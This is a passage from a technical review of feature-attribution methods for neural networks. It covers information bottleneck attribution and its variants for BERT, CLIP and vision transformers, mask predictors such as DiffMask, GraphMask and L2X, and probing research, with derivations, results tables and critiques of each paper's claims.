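$$I[R; Z] = \mathbb{E}_R\big[ D_{KL}[P(Z \mid R)\,\|\,P(Z)] \big].$$

This compares the distribution of $Z$ for a known activation with its distribution over all images. The first is a normal distribution, but the second has no usable formula, since it mixes together every activation the layer could produce. Schulz and colleagues replace it with a simple stand-in $Q = \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2)$, the distribution of the noise itself. Multiplying and dividing by $q(z)$ inside the logarithm gives

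$$\log \frac{p(z \mid r)}{p(z)} = \log \frac{p(z \mid r)}{q(z)} - \log \frac{p(z)}{q(z)},$$

and averaging both sides over $r$ and $z$ gives

$$I[R; Z] = \mathbb{E}_R\big[ D_{KL}[P(Z \mid R)\,\|\,Q(Z)] \big] - D_{KL}[P(Z)\,\|\,Q(Z)].$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so the first term on the right is at least as large as the true mutual information. This upper bound is the information loss $\mathcal{L}_I$, and the full loss is

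$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_I.$$

The stand-in $Q$ treats activations as normally distributed and independent of each other. They are not independent, but the inequality holds for any $Q$, so a poor choice can only make the estimate too high.

### What a single activation scores

The information loss has an exact formula for each activation. Let $d$ be the activation's distance from its mean, in standard deviations. After the same rescaling, $Z$ has mean $\lambda d$ and standard deviation $1 - \lambda$, while $Q$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The KL divergence between these two normal distributions is

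$$-\ln(1-\lambda) + \frac{(1-\lambda)^2 + \lambda^2 d^2}{2} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and dividing by $\ln 2 = 0.693$ converts it to bits. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $d = 2$, the three parts are 0.693, 0.625 and −0.5, which add up to 0.818 nats, or 1.18 bits.

| Gate $\lambda$ | Bits at $d = 0$ | Bits at $d = 1$ | Bits at $d = 2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
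| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| 0.9 | 2.61 | 3.19 | 4.94 |
| 0.993 | 6.50 | 7.21 | 9.35 |

An activation exactly at its mean still scores 0.46 bits when the gate is half open, and its score falls to zero only when the gate is closed. Knowing that a value is average is information, just as a normal temperature reading for the season rules out a heat wave. A half-open gate halves the noise, so the signal reaching later layers indicates that the activation is probably close to average.

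Part of the 0.46 bits comes from the approximation. If the activation is normally distributed and $\lambda$ is always 0.5, signal and noise have equal variance, and the true mutual information is exactly 0.5 bits. The bound averages 0.64 bits in the same case. The extra 0.14 bits arise because $Q$ has twice the variance of $Z$.

The distance $d$ appears only in the term $\lambda^2 d^2 / 2$, so if all gates are equally open, the map ranks activations by how unusual they are, whether or not the classifier uses them. The scores reflect the decision only to the extent that optimization has made the gates differ.

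Small scores also add up across dimensions. A BERT-base hidden state has 768 dimensions, and a gate of 0.1 on all of them gives a bound of about 17 bits for the token when the squared distances average 1. If several dimensions carry the same signal, the bound counts it once for each, so the total can be far too high. Schulz and colleagues present bits as an absolute scale for comparing inputs and models, but a higher total for one model may only mean that it stores the same evidence in more channels.

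### Fitting a mask to one image

IBA first estimates the mean and variance of every activation in the chosen layer from a set of images. It then fits a separate mask to each image it explains:

1. Write each gate as $\lambda = \sigma(\alpha)$, where $\sigma$ is the same squeezing function as in the Hard Concrete gate, and set every $\alpha$ to 5. The gates start at 0.993, so the network behaves almost normally.
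2. Make 10 copies of the image and add different noise to each, so that the result does not depend on one lucky draw.
3. Run the network from the chosen layer, compute the loss and adjust $\alpha$ with Adam, a common version of gradient descent. Repeat for 10 steps at a learning rate of 1.
4. Compute the information for every activation, add it up over the channels at each location and stretch the resulting grid to the size of the image.

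The network processes 100 noisy copies in total. In the paper's opening example, pixels on the monkeys' faces receive up to 3 bits each, while those on the tree receive close to zero.

The mask also needs smoothing. Many layers skip some locations when they shrink the grid, and noise at those locations does not increase the loss. An unsmoothed mask therefore develops a regular grid pattern that comes from the architecture. To prevent this, Schulz and colleagues blur the gates at every step, with $\lambda = \text{blur}(\sigma(\alpha))$. Blurring only the finished map would hide the pattern, but it would not average the gradients of neighboring gates, as blurring during optimization does.

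The penalty weight $\beta$ strongly affects the result. Schulz and colleagues express it relative to $k$, the number of activations in the layer. They prefer $\beta = 10/k$, which makes the penalty ten times the average information per activation. On ResNet-50, raising $\beta$ from $1/k$ to $10/k$ reduces this average from 0.248 to 0.098, and the network still classifies 98.4% of images correctly. At $100/k$ the average falls to 0.019 and accuracy to 42.7%, because the mask now removes evidence needed for correct classification. The same table lists 2.5 for gates still at 0.993, where the formula gives 5.0 nats, so it is safer to compare these averages with each other than to treat them as exact amounts.

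The choice of layer also matters because later layers have coarser grids, which produce blurry maps when stretched to the size of the image. Schulz and colleagues chose a layer in the middle of each network, where locations still correspond fairly well to parts of the image.

### Results on ImageNet

Schulz and colleagues compared IBA with ten other methods on ImageNet, the collection of labeled photographs that both networks trained on. One test used boxes that people had drawn around the main object. If a box contains $n$ pixels, the score is the share of the $n$ highest-rated pixels that fall inside it. The degradation test covers the image tile by tile, once starting with the most relevant tiles and once with the least relevant, and plots the class probability each time. Its score is the area between the two curves, which is large when the probability falls early in the first run and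 late in the second.

| Test | IBA at $\beta = 10/k$ | Best comparison method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boxes, ResNet-50 | 0.620 | 0.468 (Guided Grad-CAM) |
| Boxes, VGG-16 | 0.593 | 0.441 (LRP) |
| Degradation, ResNet-50, 8×8 tiles | 0.572 | 0.565 (Guided Grad-CAM) |
| Degradation, ResNet-50, 14×14 tiles | 0.571 | 0.577 (Guided Grad-CAM) |
| Degradation, VGG-16, 8×8 tiles | 0.582 | 0.555 (Guided Grad-CAM) |
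| Degradation, VGG-16, 14×14 tiles | 0.585 | 0.576 (Guided Grad-CAM) |

Guided Grad-CAM combines gradients with the activations of the last convolutional layer, and LRP passes the output score backward through the network by fixed rules.

IBA's lead on the boxes is large, but that test mostly measures plausibility. In the paper's own example, a network might recognize a locomotive by the tracks. A faithful map would then highlight the tracks and lose points, since they lie largely outside the box. Degradation tests the network more directly, though it has its own flaws, and there IBA's lead on ResNet-50 is only 0.007 and disappears with larger tiles. Schulz and colleagues also tuned IBA's settings to maximize the degradation score but ran the other methods with their inventors' recommended settings, so a difference of 0.007 is too small to show an advantage.

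They also trained a version that predicts the mask with a second network, the Readout Bottleneck, which scored lower in all six tests.

### What zero bits guarantees

Schulz and colleagues say that IBA guarantees that regions with scores close to zero are not necessary for the decision. The mathematical part of this claim is sound, because if the upper bound is zero, the true mutual information is zero too. The bound is an average over images, while a map describes only one, but this difference doesn't matter at exactly zero. The formula for a single activation gives zero only if $\lambda = 0$, in which case only noise gets through.

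In practice the gates never quite reach zero. Ten Adam steps at a learning rate of 1 can take $\alpha$ from 5 to about −5, where $\lambda$ is 0.007 and a typical activation scores about 0.0001 bits. The chosen layer of ResNet-50 has 512 channels at each of 784 locations, so even a map that looks empty everywhere can have a total bound of about 39 bits. Naming one of 1,000 classes takes only 10 bits, so the bound does not rule out that the network uses this signal to identify the class, though a real network could hardly use one so faint. The same check as for leaks in DiffMask would show whether it does for a given image.

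The guarantee also depends on the model keeping its prediction when the noise is added. At $\beta = 1000/k$ the optimizer discards everything, so every region scores zero and the probability of the correct class falls to 0. A reader who saw only the map would conclude that no part of the image was necessary. Anyone who reports a region as unnecessary should therefore also report the class probability under the mask.

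The loss rewards a high probability for the target class, even if this changes the network's original output. When the target is the true label, the mask can correct the network's mistakes by hiding evidence for other classes. ResNet-50 classifies 76.0% of the images correctly without a mask and 98.4% with masks at $\beta = 10/k$. For at least 22% of the images, the mask therefore supports a prediction that the network did not originally make. Using the network's own prediction as the target partly fixes this, but the mask can still raise that prediction's probability from 55% to nearly 100%. DiffMask penalizes such changes by limiting the KL divergence.

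The guarantee also covers only a location in the chosen layer, as with DiffMask's gates on hidden states. It does not cover the pixels at that location, because earlier filters have spread information about them to neighboring locations.

Even when every premise holds, the guarantee covers only the run with noise. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that the network might still use information from a zero-scored area when no noise is present. A score of zero bits therefore shows only that the network can manage without the region. This is hindsight bias again. If a photograph shows two dogs, the optimizer may replace one with noise and give it zero bits, although the network normally uses both. The paper warns that IBA may discard evidence in images with several objects of the same class, and that repeated runs may produce slightly different maps.

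### Noise on words instead of activations

A year earlier, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Deep and Unified Understanding of Deep Neural Models in NLP*, had used learned noise to find out how much of each word a hidden state retains. They add noise with standard deviation $\sigma_i$ to the vector of word $i$ and look for the largest noise that leaves a chosen hidden state $s$ nearly unchanged. The loss is

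$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \sigma_i \;+\; w\; \mathbb{E}\left[ \frac{\lVert \Phi(\tilde{x}) - s \rVert^2}{\sigma_S^2} \right],$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the noisy input, $\Phi$ computes the hidden state from it, $\sigma_S^2$ is the usual variance of that state, and $w$ sets the price of changing it. If a word tolerates a lot of noise, the hidden state has discarded most of its information. In "It is very funny!", the noise on "It" can grow large while the noise on "funny" has to stay small. Each doubling of $\sigma_i$ adds one bit of uncertainty per dimension of the word's vector.

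This differs from attribution to the output, as Guan and colleagues point out. A hidden state can contain information about a word that the final decision never uses. Even if $s$ is the last hidden state before the output, a two-class decision depends only on the difference between the two class scores, whereas the loss penalizes changes to $s$ in every direction. Their measure may therefore give a high score to a word that has no effect on the answer.

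The measure makes layers and models easier to compare because it doesn't depend on the size of a layer's gradients. Guan and colleagues applied it to BERT, a smaller transformer, an LSTM (which reads words in order) and a convolutional network, on three datasets. In one movie-review sentence, BERT discarded words such as "to" and "it" in its early layers and kept "charm" and "memorable" until the end. Across 100 sentences, BERT's last hidden state mostly retained words like "film" and "comedy", while the other models often retained "and", "the" and "a".

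The measure also helped to diagnose a training problem. When Guan and colleagues trained the small transformer with their strongest penalty on large weights, its last layer retained only the word "rare" from that sentence. With half the penalty, it also retained "charm" but still lost "memorable". They concluded that the full penalty was too strong, which was consistent with the lower accuracy of the models trained with it.

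*A Unified Understanding of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) later extended the measure to show which class a word supports and how words combine into phrases. The original measure gives only an amount of information, so "superb" and "awful" could receive the same score in a sentiment model.

### Information bottlenecks in BERT

*Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2020) applies IBA to BERT to explain decisions about text. The method adds noise to the hidden states after one layer, with a separate gate for each dimension, and minimizes the same loss. Each token's score is the sum over its dimensions.

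They then removed the 11% of tokens with the highest scores and measured how far the probability of the target class fell. The comparison methods were integrated gradients and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's predictions on altered copies of the input. The IBA scores in the table come from a bottleneck after layer 9, but they ran the test on the original BERT without added noise.

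| Dataset | Random | LIME | Integrated gradients | IBA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDB (movie reviews) | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.090 | 0.229 |
| MNLI matched (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.106 | 0.244 | 0.226 | 0.374 |
| MNLI mismatched (same task, other kinds of text) | 0.106 | 0.260 | 0.233 | 0.367 |
| AG News (news topics) | 0.008 | 0.033 | 0.036 | 0.029 |
| RTE (same task as MNLI, another dataset) | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.043 | 0.059 |

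On IMDB, the drop for IBA is 2.5 times that for integrated gradients, and on MNLI it is about 1.5 times that for the better comparison method. Jiang and colleagues summarize their results as an advantage across four datasets, but on AG News IBA does worse than both comparison methods. All the drops on AG News are small, perhaps because many words in a news item indicate its topic, so losing a few changes little whichever method picks them.

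Jiang and colleagues found that the results depend heavily on which layer they insert the noise into. Layer 9 was among the best when they compared layers on IMDB with the same kind of test, so the IMDB result may somewhat overstate how well the method works. The MNLI results are stronger evidence, as long as the layer was not chosen for those datasets too.

They also found that when $\beta$ is one millionth or less, the map performs about as well as one made from the raw hidden states. This follows from the formula for a single activation, because with almost no penalty on information, the gates stay nearly open everywhere and the scores differ mainly through $d^2$. Such a map shows which hidden states are unusual but reveals little about the decision. A simple check is to compare the fitted map with the map before any optimization. If they match closely, optimization has barely changed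 the gates.

### Explaining image-text models without labels

IBA needs a target class, which some models do not have. CLIP, for example, turns an image and a text into two vectors, called embeddings, that point in similar directions if the text fits the image. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (Wang, Rudner and Wilson, 2023) replaces the class probability with the cosine similarity between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Its method, M2IB, puts noise into one encoder at a time and keeps the information that makes that encoder's embedding similar to the other input's embedding. The same photograph can then have different maps for "dog" and "ball".

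On chest X-rays, they measured how much the highest-scored part of each map overlapped with the boxes that mark the finding described in the text. M2IB reached 22.59%, and the best comparison method 21.65%. M2IB had a clearer lead when they weighted each pixel by its score to keep only the important parts of the X-ray. This increased the image's similarity to the text for 45.9% of the images, against 35.1% for the next best method. But M2IB directly optimizes this similarity, so the test favors it.

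M2IB's results on text were weaker. Keeping the top half of the tokens raised the similarity for 38.6% of web captions, compared with 46.9% for Kernel SHAP, which estimates each token's contribution by trying many combinations. Wang and colleagues explain that methods of this kind can try most of the possible masks when a text is short. A caption of ten tokens has only 1,024 subsets, so there is little need for gradient descent. M2IB took 1.2 seconds for an image-text pair, while RISE, which tests random masks, took 7.8. M2IB's maps change noticeably with the layer, $\beta$ and the amount of noise, and none of these has a clearly correct value.

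Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, try to remove this dependence. They object that random noise makes results vary between runs, that $\beta$ can change an explanation completely, and that scores in bits are never negative. In one of their examples, M2IB highlights a cat's face although the text is about a dog. Their method, NIB, uses a single gate $\lambda$ for the whole layer, opens it gradually from 0 to 1 and reduces the noise to zero. The score of location $i$ is

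$$A(z_i) = \sum_c z_{ic} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(\lambda z)}{\partial (\lambda z_{ic})}\, d\lambda,$$

where $z_{ic}$ is the activation in channel $c$ and $S$ is the cosine similarity. Features that reduce the similarity can now have negative scores.

This is the formula for integrated gradients on a hidden layer, starting from all zeros. NIB no longer learns a mask, and using zeros as the neutral starting point brings back the problems of zero replacement. Its bottleneck also no longer limits information, because without noise $0.01z$ contains all the information in $z$. The theory compares upper bounds on information that grow as the noise shrinks, and at zero noise both bounds are infinite for any open gate. NIB may still produce good attributions, but they are no longer measured in bits, and the argument about zero-scored regions no longer applies.

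NIB does well in the paper's tests. When only the important half of a text is kept, the average loss of similarity on web captions is 0.27 points for NIB and 1.71 for M2IB. NIB is also more than twice as fast there, at 1.58 explanations per second against 0.66. However, the user still has to choose a layer, and on ImageNet the loss for texts is 0.42 at layer 9 but 2.42 at layer 6. Computing the integral more precisely, with 20 steps instead of 5, raises the text loss on web captions from 0.21 to 0.47. This suggests that the good scores don't come from computing the integral exactly.

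### One set of gates for many layers

*Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) keeps the noise and addresses the choice of layer. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and processes them like tokens. When Hong and colleagues ran ordinary IBA at different layers, they got different maps for the same decision. For one image, the map from one layer highlighted a barrel, and maps from later layers highlighted different parts of the wheels. No layer consistently gave the best map. Combining the maps from all the layers improved the scores only for images the model classified with high confidence, and it required a new optimization for every layer.

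CoIBA, the method of Hong and colleagues, gives each patch a single gate and uses it in many layers at once. Each layer receives the noisy output of the layer below and adds more noise, and the loss penalizes the average information across layers. Hong and colleagues apply the gates from layer 4 to layer 12 in the smaller models and from layer 8 to layer 24 in the larger ones, and optimize them with 10 Adam steps, as in IBA. All channels of a patch share the gate, because channel 5 in one layer does not correspond to channel 5 in the next.

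Sharing the gates strengthens the claim that a patch is unnecessary. Noise added only at layer 9 leaves eight layers in which the patch's content can spread to other positions, while noise from layer 4 onward limits this to the layers before layer 4. But a closed gate also stops the model from using that position to store information from other patches, so it tests more than the patch's own content. As in IBA, the model may still use the patch when there is no noise.

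### Training with the noise in place

All of these methods add noise to a network that never trained with it. Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, argues that this raises doubts about faithfulness, since the network may behave differently under unfamiliar noise. This is the training coverage problem again. Murphy instead trains small vision transformers from scratch with noisy bottlenecks on all 36 attention heads, which carry information between patches, so the network learns to work with the noise. The training loss penalizes the information that passes through each head.

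On 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy ranges from 69.2% with no communication between patches to 78.2% for an ordinary transformer. Only one head stays active under the highest penalty on information, and it appears to mark patches that resemble others elsewhere in the image. Murphy tested this by copying a patch to 4, 16 and 64 other places, and the head's signal grew with the number of copies.

This gives the measurements a firmer basis, but they describe a different network. Even with no penalty on information, the models with bottlenecks remain about one percentage point less accurate than the ordinary transformer, and each penalty strength requires a new training run. The approach suits people who can choose how to build a model. For an existing model, noise remains an unfamiliar input, and a map in bits reflects both the model's response to that noise and the input information its decision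 depends on.

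## One mask per example or one predictor for all examples

Better gates and better noise make the search for a mask more accurate, but they cannot remove hindsight bias, because even an exact search has it. De Cao and colleagues therefore replace the search with a mask predictor, a small network that takes the studied model's internal vectors as input and outputs the gates. In DiffMask, this predictor is trained on a whole dataset and then produces masks for new examples without further optimization. Researchers call this amortization, because the same training is used for all later explanations. It saves time, but De Cao and colleagues also want to prevent the predictor from using shortcuts that happen to work for one input.

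### The argument against searching

The argument has three steps:

1. Erasure accepts any mask that leaves the output unchanged, and it prefers the smallest.
2. A model can reach the same output from a reduced input by a different route from the one it took on the full input.
3. The output can therefore survive the loss of a token that the model did use in the full run.

The second step is an empirical claim, illustrated by the question about where the Broncos practiced. Exact erasure on BERT-large kept essentially only the answer and dropped the rest of the input, including the question. A model that receives only "Stanford University" has little else to pick as its answer, so this result doesn't mean that the model ignored the question when it had the whole passage.

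The proposed remedy also needs a premise that is easier to dispute, that a part counts as unused at some layer only if a simple network can predict, from what the model has computed up to that layer, that the part is safe to drop. For this purpose, Schlichtkrull and colleagues require in GraphMask, their related method for graphs, that the predictor's parameters be learned from many examples and that the predictor have no look-ahead, meaning access to later layers. De Cao and colleagues describe the result as what the model "knows" at a layer, which in practice means what a small network can predict from that layer's hidden states.

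### Counting digits with a predictor

In the digit-counting model, a small feed-forward layer combines each digit separately with the query and produces a hidden state of two numbers. A GRU then reads these states in order and does the counting. For example, the query could again be "8 and 1" and the sequence 8 3 1 8 5 8 1.

A predictor that sees only the digit embeddings has no access to the query, so it cannot tell which digits matter and keeps all seven. After the feed-forward layer, each hidden state shows whether its digit matches the query, so the predictor can drop the 3 and the 5. It cannot safely drop more. It sees one position at a time and applies the same rule everywhere, so it has to treat all 8s alike and all 1s alike. With a model that counts perfectly, the possible rules give these outputs on two sequences:

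| Digits kept | 8 3 1 8 5 8 1 (correct: yes) | 8 1 1 4 (correct: no) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8s and 1s | yes | no |
| only 8s | yes | yes |
| only 1s | no | no |
| neither | no | no |

Only the rule that keeps both kinds of digit is right every time, so the predictor keeps five digits, while erasure kept a single 8.

To score the methods, De Cao and colleagues needed to know the correct attribution. They plotted the two-number hidden states and found that straight lines separate the digits in the query from the rest. They concluded that the feed-forward layer filters the digits and the GRU counts what is left, so the credit should be spread evenly over the hidden states of all the 8s and 1s. They then measured each method's distance from this answer with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 0.69 for distributions that do not overlap. In the example above,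 giving all the credit to one 8 scores 0.42. The averages over the test set were:

| Method | Divergence from the correct attribution |
| --- | --- |
| DiffMask | 0.00 |
| Information bottleneck (IBA) | 0.18 |
| Learned noise on words (Guan and colleagues) | 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.27 |
| Exact erasure | 0.27 |

This is strong evidence that DiffMask finds the digits the model has to count, but weaker evidence that erasure is wrong. The correct answer in this test is everything the model has to take into account, whereas erasure is meant to find something that is enough to produce the output, such as a single 8.

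### Counting colored edges

Schlichtkrull and colleagues built a similar test for graph neural networks, which store a vector for each node and update it with messages passed along the edges. Each example has 6 to 12 outer nodes, each connected to a central node by a colored edge, and the model outputs whether one color occurs more often than another. The model answered every example correctly. The correct mask keeps all edges of the two colors being compared and drops the rest.

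| Method | F1 | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GraphMask with amortization | 99.4 | 98.8 | 100.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 90.8 | 88.3 | 93.5 |
| Information bottleneck | 52.6 | 55.3 | 51.5 |
| GraphMask without amortization | 41.2 | 96.7 | 26.2 |
| GNNExplainer (soft gates for each example) | 28.7 | 100.0 | 16.8 |
| Exact erasure | 28.6 | 100.0 | 16.7 |

Both versions of GraphMask use the same kind of gate and the same penalty, so the rise in F1 from 41.2 to 99.4 is good evidence for the shared predictor. The per-example methods have high precision because the few edges they keep are relevant. Their recall is low because they can keep just one edge of the first color when the answer is yes and no edges when it is no, and still get the same answer.

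Integrated gradients does well without a predictor, so a method can largely avoid hindsight bias without amortization, at least on this task. It doesn't search for a small subset, so nothing makes it stop at one edge. However, its scores varied with the number of edges in the graph, so no single cutoff always separated relevant edges from irrelevant ones. Schlichtkrull and colleagues also warn that in deeper graph networks it underestimates information that travels along many edges.

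Amortization is not enough by itself. Schlichtkrull and colleagues adapted the information bottleneck to use a predictor with the same restrictions as GraphMask's, trained on the whole dataset and without look-ahead, and it still reached only 52.6. Unlike GraphMask, it replaces messages with noise, uses a different penalty and has gates that never fully close. The experiment does not show which of these differences matters most.

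In the BERT ablation, per-example training closed every gate because the replacement vector supplied the answer. This is a different failure from finding a small sufficient subset, so the ablation is less informative about hindsight bias. Learning the replacement vector on the whole dataset, freezing it and then fitting only the gates to each sentence would isolate the effect of amortization, but De Cao and colleagues do not report such a run.

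### What each predictor can see

The designs differ mainly in the information that determines the mask:

| Design | What determines the mask | Access to later layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gates fitted to one example | The loss on that example | Yes, through the loss |
| DiffMask | A token's own vector and its hidden states up to layer $\ell$ | No |
| GraphMask | The states of the two nodes an edge connects, and its message | No |
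| Readout Bottleneck | Activations from several depths | Yes |
| L2X | The whole input, through a separate network | No, it reads no hidden states |

DiffMask has one small network per layer, with a single hidden layer of 192 units for BERT-base. When it masks input tokens, each network up to layer $\ell$ outputs a vote between 0 and 1, and the gate is the product of the votes:

$$z_i = \prod_{k=0}^{\ell} v_i^{(k)}.$$

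A zero from any one layer's network removes an input token. When DiffMask masks hidden states, each layer's mask depends only on that layer's network, which reads only the hidden state in question.

The Readout Bottleneck is the amortized version of IBA. It first runs the image classifier without noise and collects activations from several depths, including layers after the one that will receive the noise. A network of three small convolutional layers turns these activations into a mask, and a second run applies the mask. Both De Cao and colleagues and Schlichtkrull and colleagues object to using the later layers, since these may already contain the decision and the predictor can choose whatever is enough to reproduce it.

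Schulz and colleagues recommend fitting a mask to each image instead, because it performs better and requires only the mean and variance of the activations. On ResNet-50, the Readout Bottleneck scored 0.484 on the object boxes and 0.536 on the degradation test with small tiles, compared with 0.620 and 0.572 for the per-image masks. The two groups used different tests, which may explain why this result seems to contradict De Cao and colleagues. Half of the degradation test removes the least relevant tiles first. Schulz and colleagues note that this favors methods that find areas sufficient for classification, and per-image optimization looks for such areas. A test of this kind cannot penalize hindsight bias, which the digit test was designed to expose.

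L2X, short for "learning to explain", is an older design. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, train a selector to pick a fixed number $k$ of input features, such as words. A second network $g$ then has to predict the studied model's output from those features alone. Training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log g(V(X) \odot X,\ Y)\big],$$

where $Y$ is an output drawn from the studied model's probabilities, $V(X)$ is the mask for input $X$, and $\odot$ multiplies each feature by its mask value. To make the choice differentiable, the selector draws $k$ random vectors that each put nearly all their weight on one feature, and takes the largest value for each feature. After training, it simply returns the $k$ features with the highest scores.

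L2X uses the studied model's outputs as targets but never runs that model on a masked input. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that L2X therefore trains a surrogate for the model. Masked inputs are familiar to $g$ because it trains on them, but a subset that is sufficient for $g$ may not be sufficient for the original model. The selector can also encode the answer in its choice of words, which requires separate tests to detect.

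No fixed $k$ is correct for the digit task, because the number of 8s and 1s varies between sequences. *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (2022) also found that L2X's rankings change with $k$. In one positive review, the word "amazing" was among the top 5 words when $k$ was 5, missing from the top 10 when $k$ was 10, and ninth when $k$ was 20. DiffMask avoids both problems by letting the number of open gates vary.

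### A predictor that could count

The perfect score on the digit task may be due more to the predictor's limited input than to amortization. DiffMask's predictor takes one position at a time, and before the GRU no hidden state contains anything about the other digits. A predictor with an attention layer over all positions could count the 8s and 1s, keep a single 8 when there are more 8s than 1s, and close every gate otherwise. It would still be amortized and have no look-ahead. On the example sequence, training would favor this solution because it produces the same output with one open gate instead of five. The predictor would then give the same answer as erasure, with the same hindsight bias.

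This is an inference from the published design, and De Cao and colleagues do not report such an experiment. They mention that their released code includes other predictor architectures and that the final results did not change much, but they don't specify whether any of those predictors could compare positions, which is the property that matters here.

One can defend the narrow predictor on the grounds that no part of the model has compared the two counts before the GRU runs, so a predictor that counts performs a computation the model has not yet performed. On this view the predictor should be weak, and keeping all the 8s and 1s correctly describes the model at that stage. But the finding depends on how much computation the predictor may do, and "without look-ahead" does not set that limit, because the hidden states taken together already contain all the information needed for counting.

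Deeper layers raise a related problem. In BERT, attention mixes positions at every layer, so the state at "superb" may soon encode that "brilliant" is also present and that the review is positive. A predictor that reads only this position can then learn to drop one of the two words, even if the model used both. The digit experiment could not reveal this problem because it tested the predictor only before the layer that does the counting.

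The problem is worse for masks over input tokens than for masks over hidden states. With a token mask, the model reruns from the beginning, so a predictor that reads a late layer can use the model's decision to choose which words to feed in. With a hidden-state mask, the model reruns only from the masked layer. If one hidden state there already stores the answer, dropping the others correctly shows that the later layers don't need them, though those layers may still use the other states when they are present.

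Amortization also fails to protect against redundancy throughout a dataset. Suppose that every review contains its rating twice, once as "5/5" and once as "five stars", and that the model averages the two. A shared predictor can learn to keep "5/5" and drop "five stars" every time, because it only has to recognize the words.

### What research on probes adds

The closest published form of this objection concerns probes, which are small networks that predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's hidden states. De Cao and colleagues themselves compare their predictor to a probe. A probe's success may come from the hidden states or from the probe's own ability to learn the task. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

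Their check is a control task with random labels, which only the probe itself can learn. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. They found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy at predicting parts of speech. This supports De Cao and colleagues' choice of a simple predictor, although DiffMask's one-hidden-layer network is already more flexible than a linear probe.

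Control tasks have problems too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) assigned a random part of speech to each distinct word, and its probe reached 74.5% accuracy on these labels, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real ones. This gap would make the probe the least selective of those compared, but another test in the same paper indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that hidden states cannot contain the information needed for random labels. For example, if each word always has the same random label, a hidden state that identifies the word is enough to predict that label.

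A deeper difficulty is defining what a layer "knows". Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, recall an earlier result that hidden states hold exactly the same information about a task as the original sentence, so information alone cannot show that a deep layer "knows" more than the input. They propose a measure that depends on how easily the information can be extracted with limited background knowledge. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) instead chooses the probe's architecture to estimate how much information the model itself could extract. It notes that this is only an upper bound on what the model does extract.

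That principle would favor the stronger predictor in the digit task. The next part of the model is a GRU that can count, so the predictor should be able to count too, and it could then keep a single 8. The two toy experiments therefore support narrow predictors in particular, but they don't show how narrow a predictor should be for BERT.

Researchers still use control tasks on larger models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents selectivity as a baseline for judging probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether patching a hidden state into another run will lead to success. These probes resemble mask predictors, which also predict the effect of an intervention from a hidden state.

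Earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognizing the position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among hidden states from the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control on AUROC, which measures how well a score separates two groups (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The average margin was 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen.

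A similar control would be useful for DiffMask, because its token predictor receives the word's own vector along with its hidden state. The predictor could learn which words are usually safe to drop and ignore everything the model has computed. One could test this by retraining the predictor with hidden states swapped between occurrences of the same word in different sentences. If the new masks are as small as the original ones and preserve the output equally well, the masks reflect which words appear more than how the model processes the sentence.

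### When a predictor saves time

A trained predictor explains a new example with one run of the studied model and a pass through a small network. Per-example methods need many more runs. IBA runs 100 noisy copies of each image through the model, and De Cao and colleagues used 500 optimization steps per example for the two noise-based methods in the digit comparison.

DiffMask's predictor has to be trained before it can be used. For the sentiment experiment, this took 100 passes over 8,544 sentences, or 854,400 training steps on single sentences. If each step takes about as much compute as a step of per-example optimization, this equals 500 steps on each of about 1,700 sentences. Someone who only wanted one mask for each of the 1,101 validation sentences would have used less compute by fitting them separately. A predictor for many layers starts saving compute after fewer sentences, because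 a per-example method has to start again for each layer.

A cheaper way to train a predictor is to have it copy explanations from a slower method. Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, show that these training labels can be very noisy. If $a(x)$ is the correct explanation of $x$ and $\tilde{a}(x)$ is a noisy estimate that is right on average, then for a predictor $p$

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert p(x) - \tilde{a}(x) \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert p(x) - a(x) \rVert^2 + \text{noise},$$

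where the noise term does not depend on $p$. Minimizing the left side therefore also minimizes the predictor's real error. If a token's correct score is 0.6, labels of 0.2 and 1.0 in equal numbers still teach the predictor 0.6. Noise only slows training, but a systematic error in the labels teaches the wrong scores. Covert and colleagues often found a tenfold speedup over existing methods. For scoring the value of training examples, the predictor was generally more efficient than separate computation once it had more than about a thousand examples to learn from.

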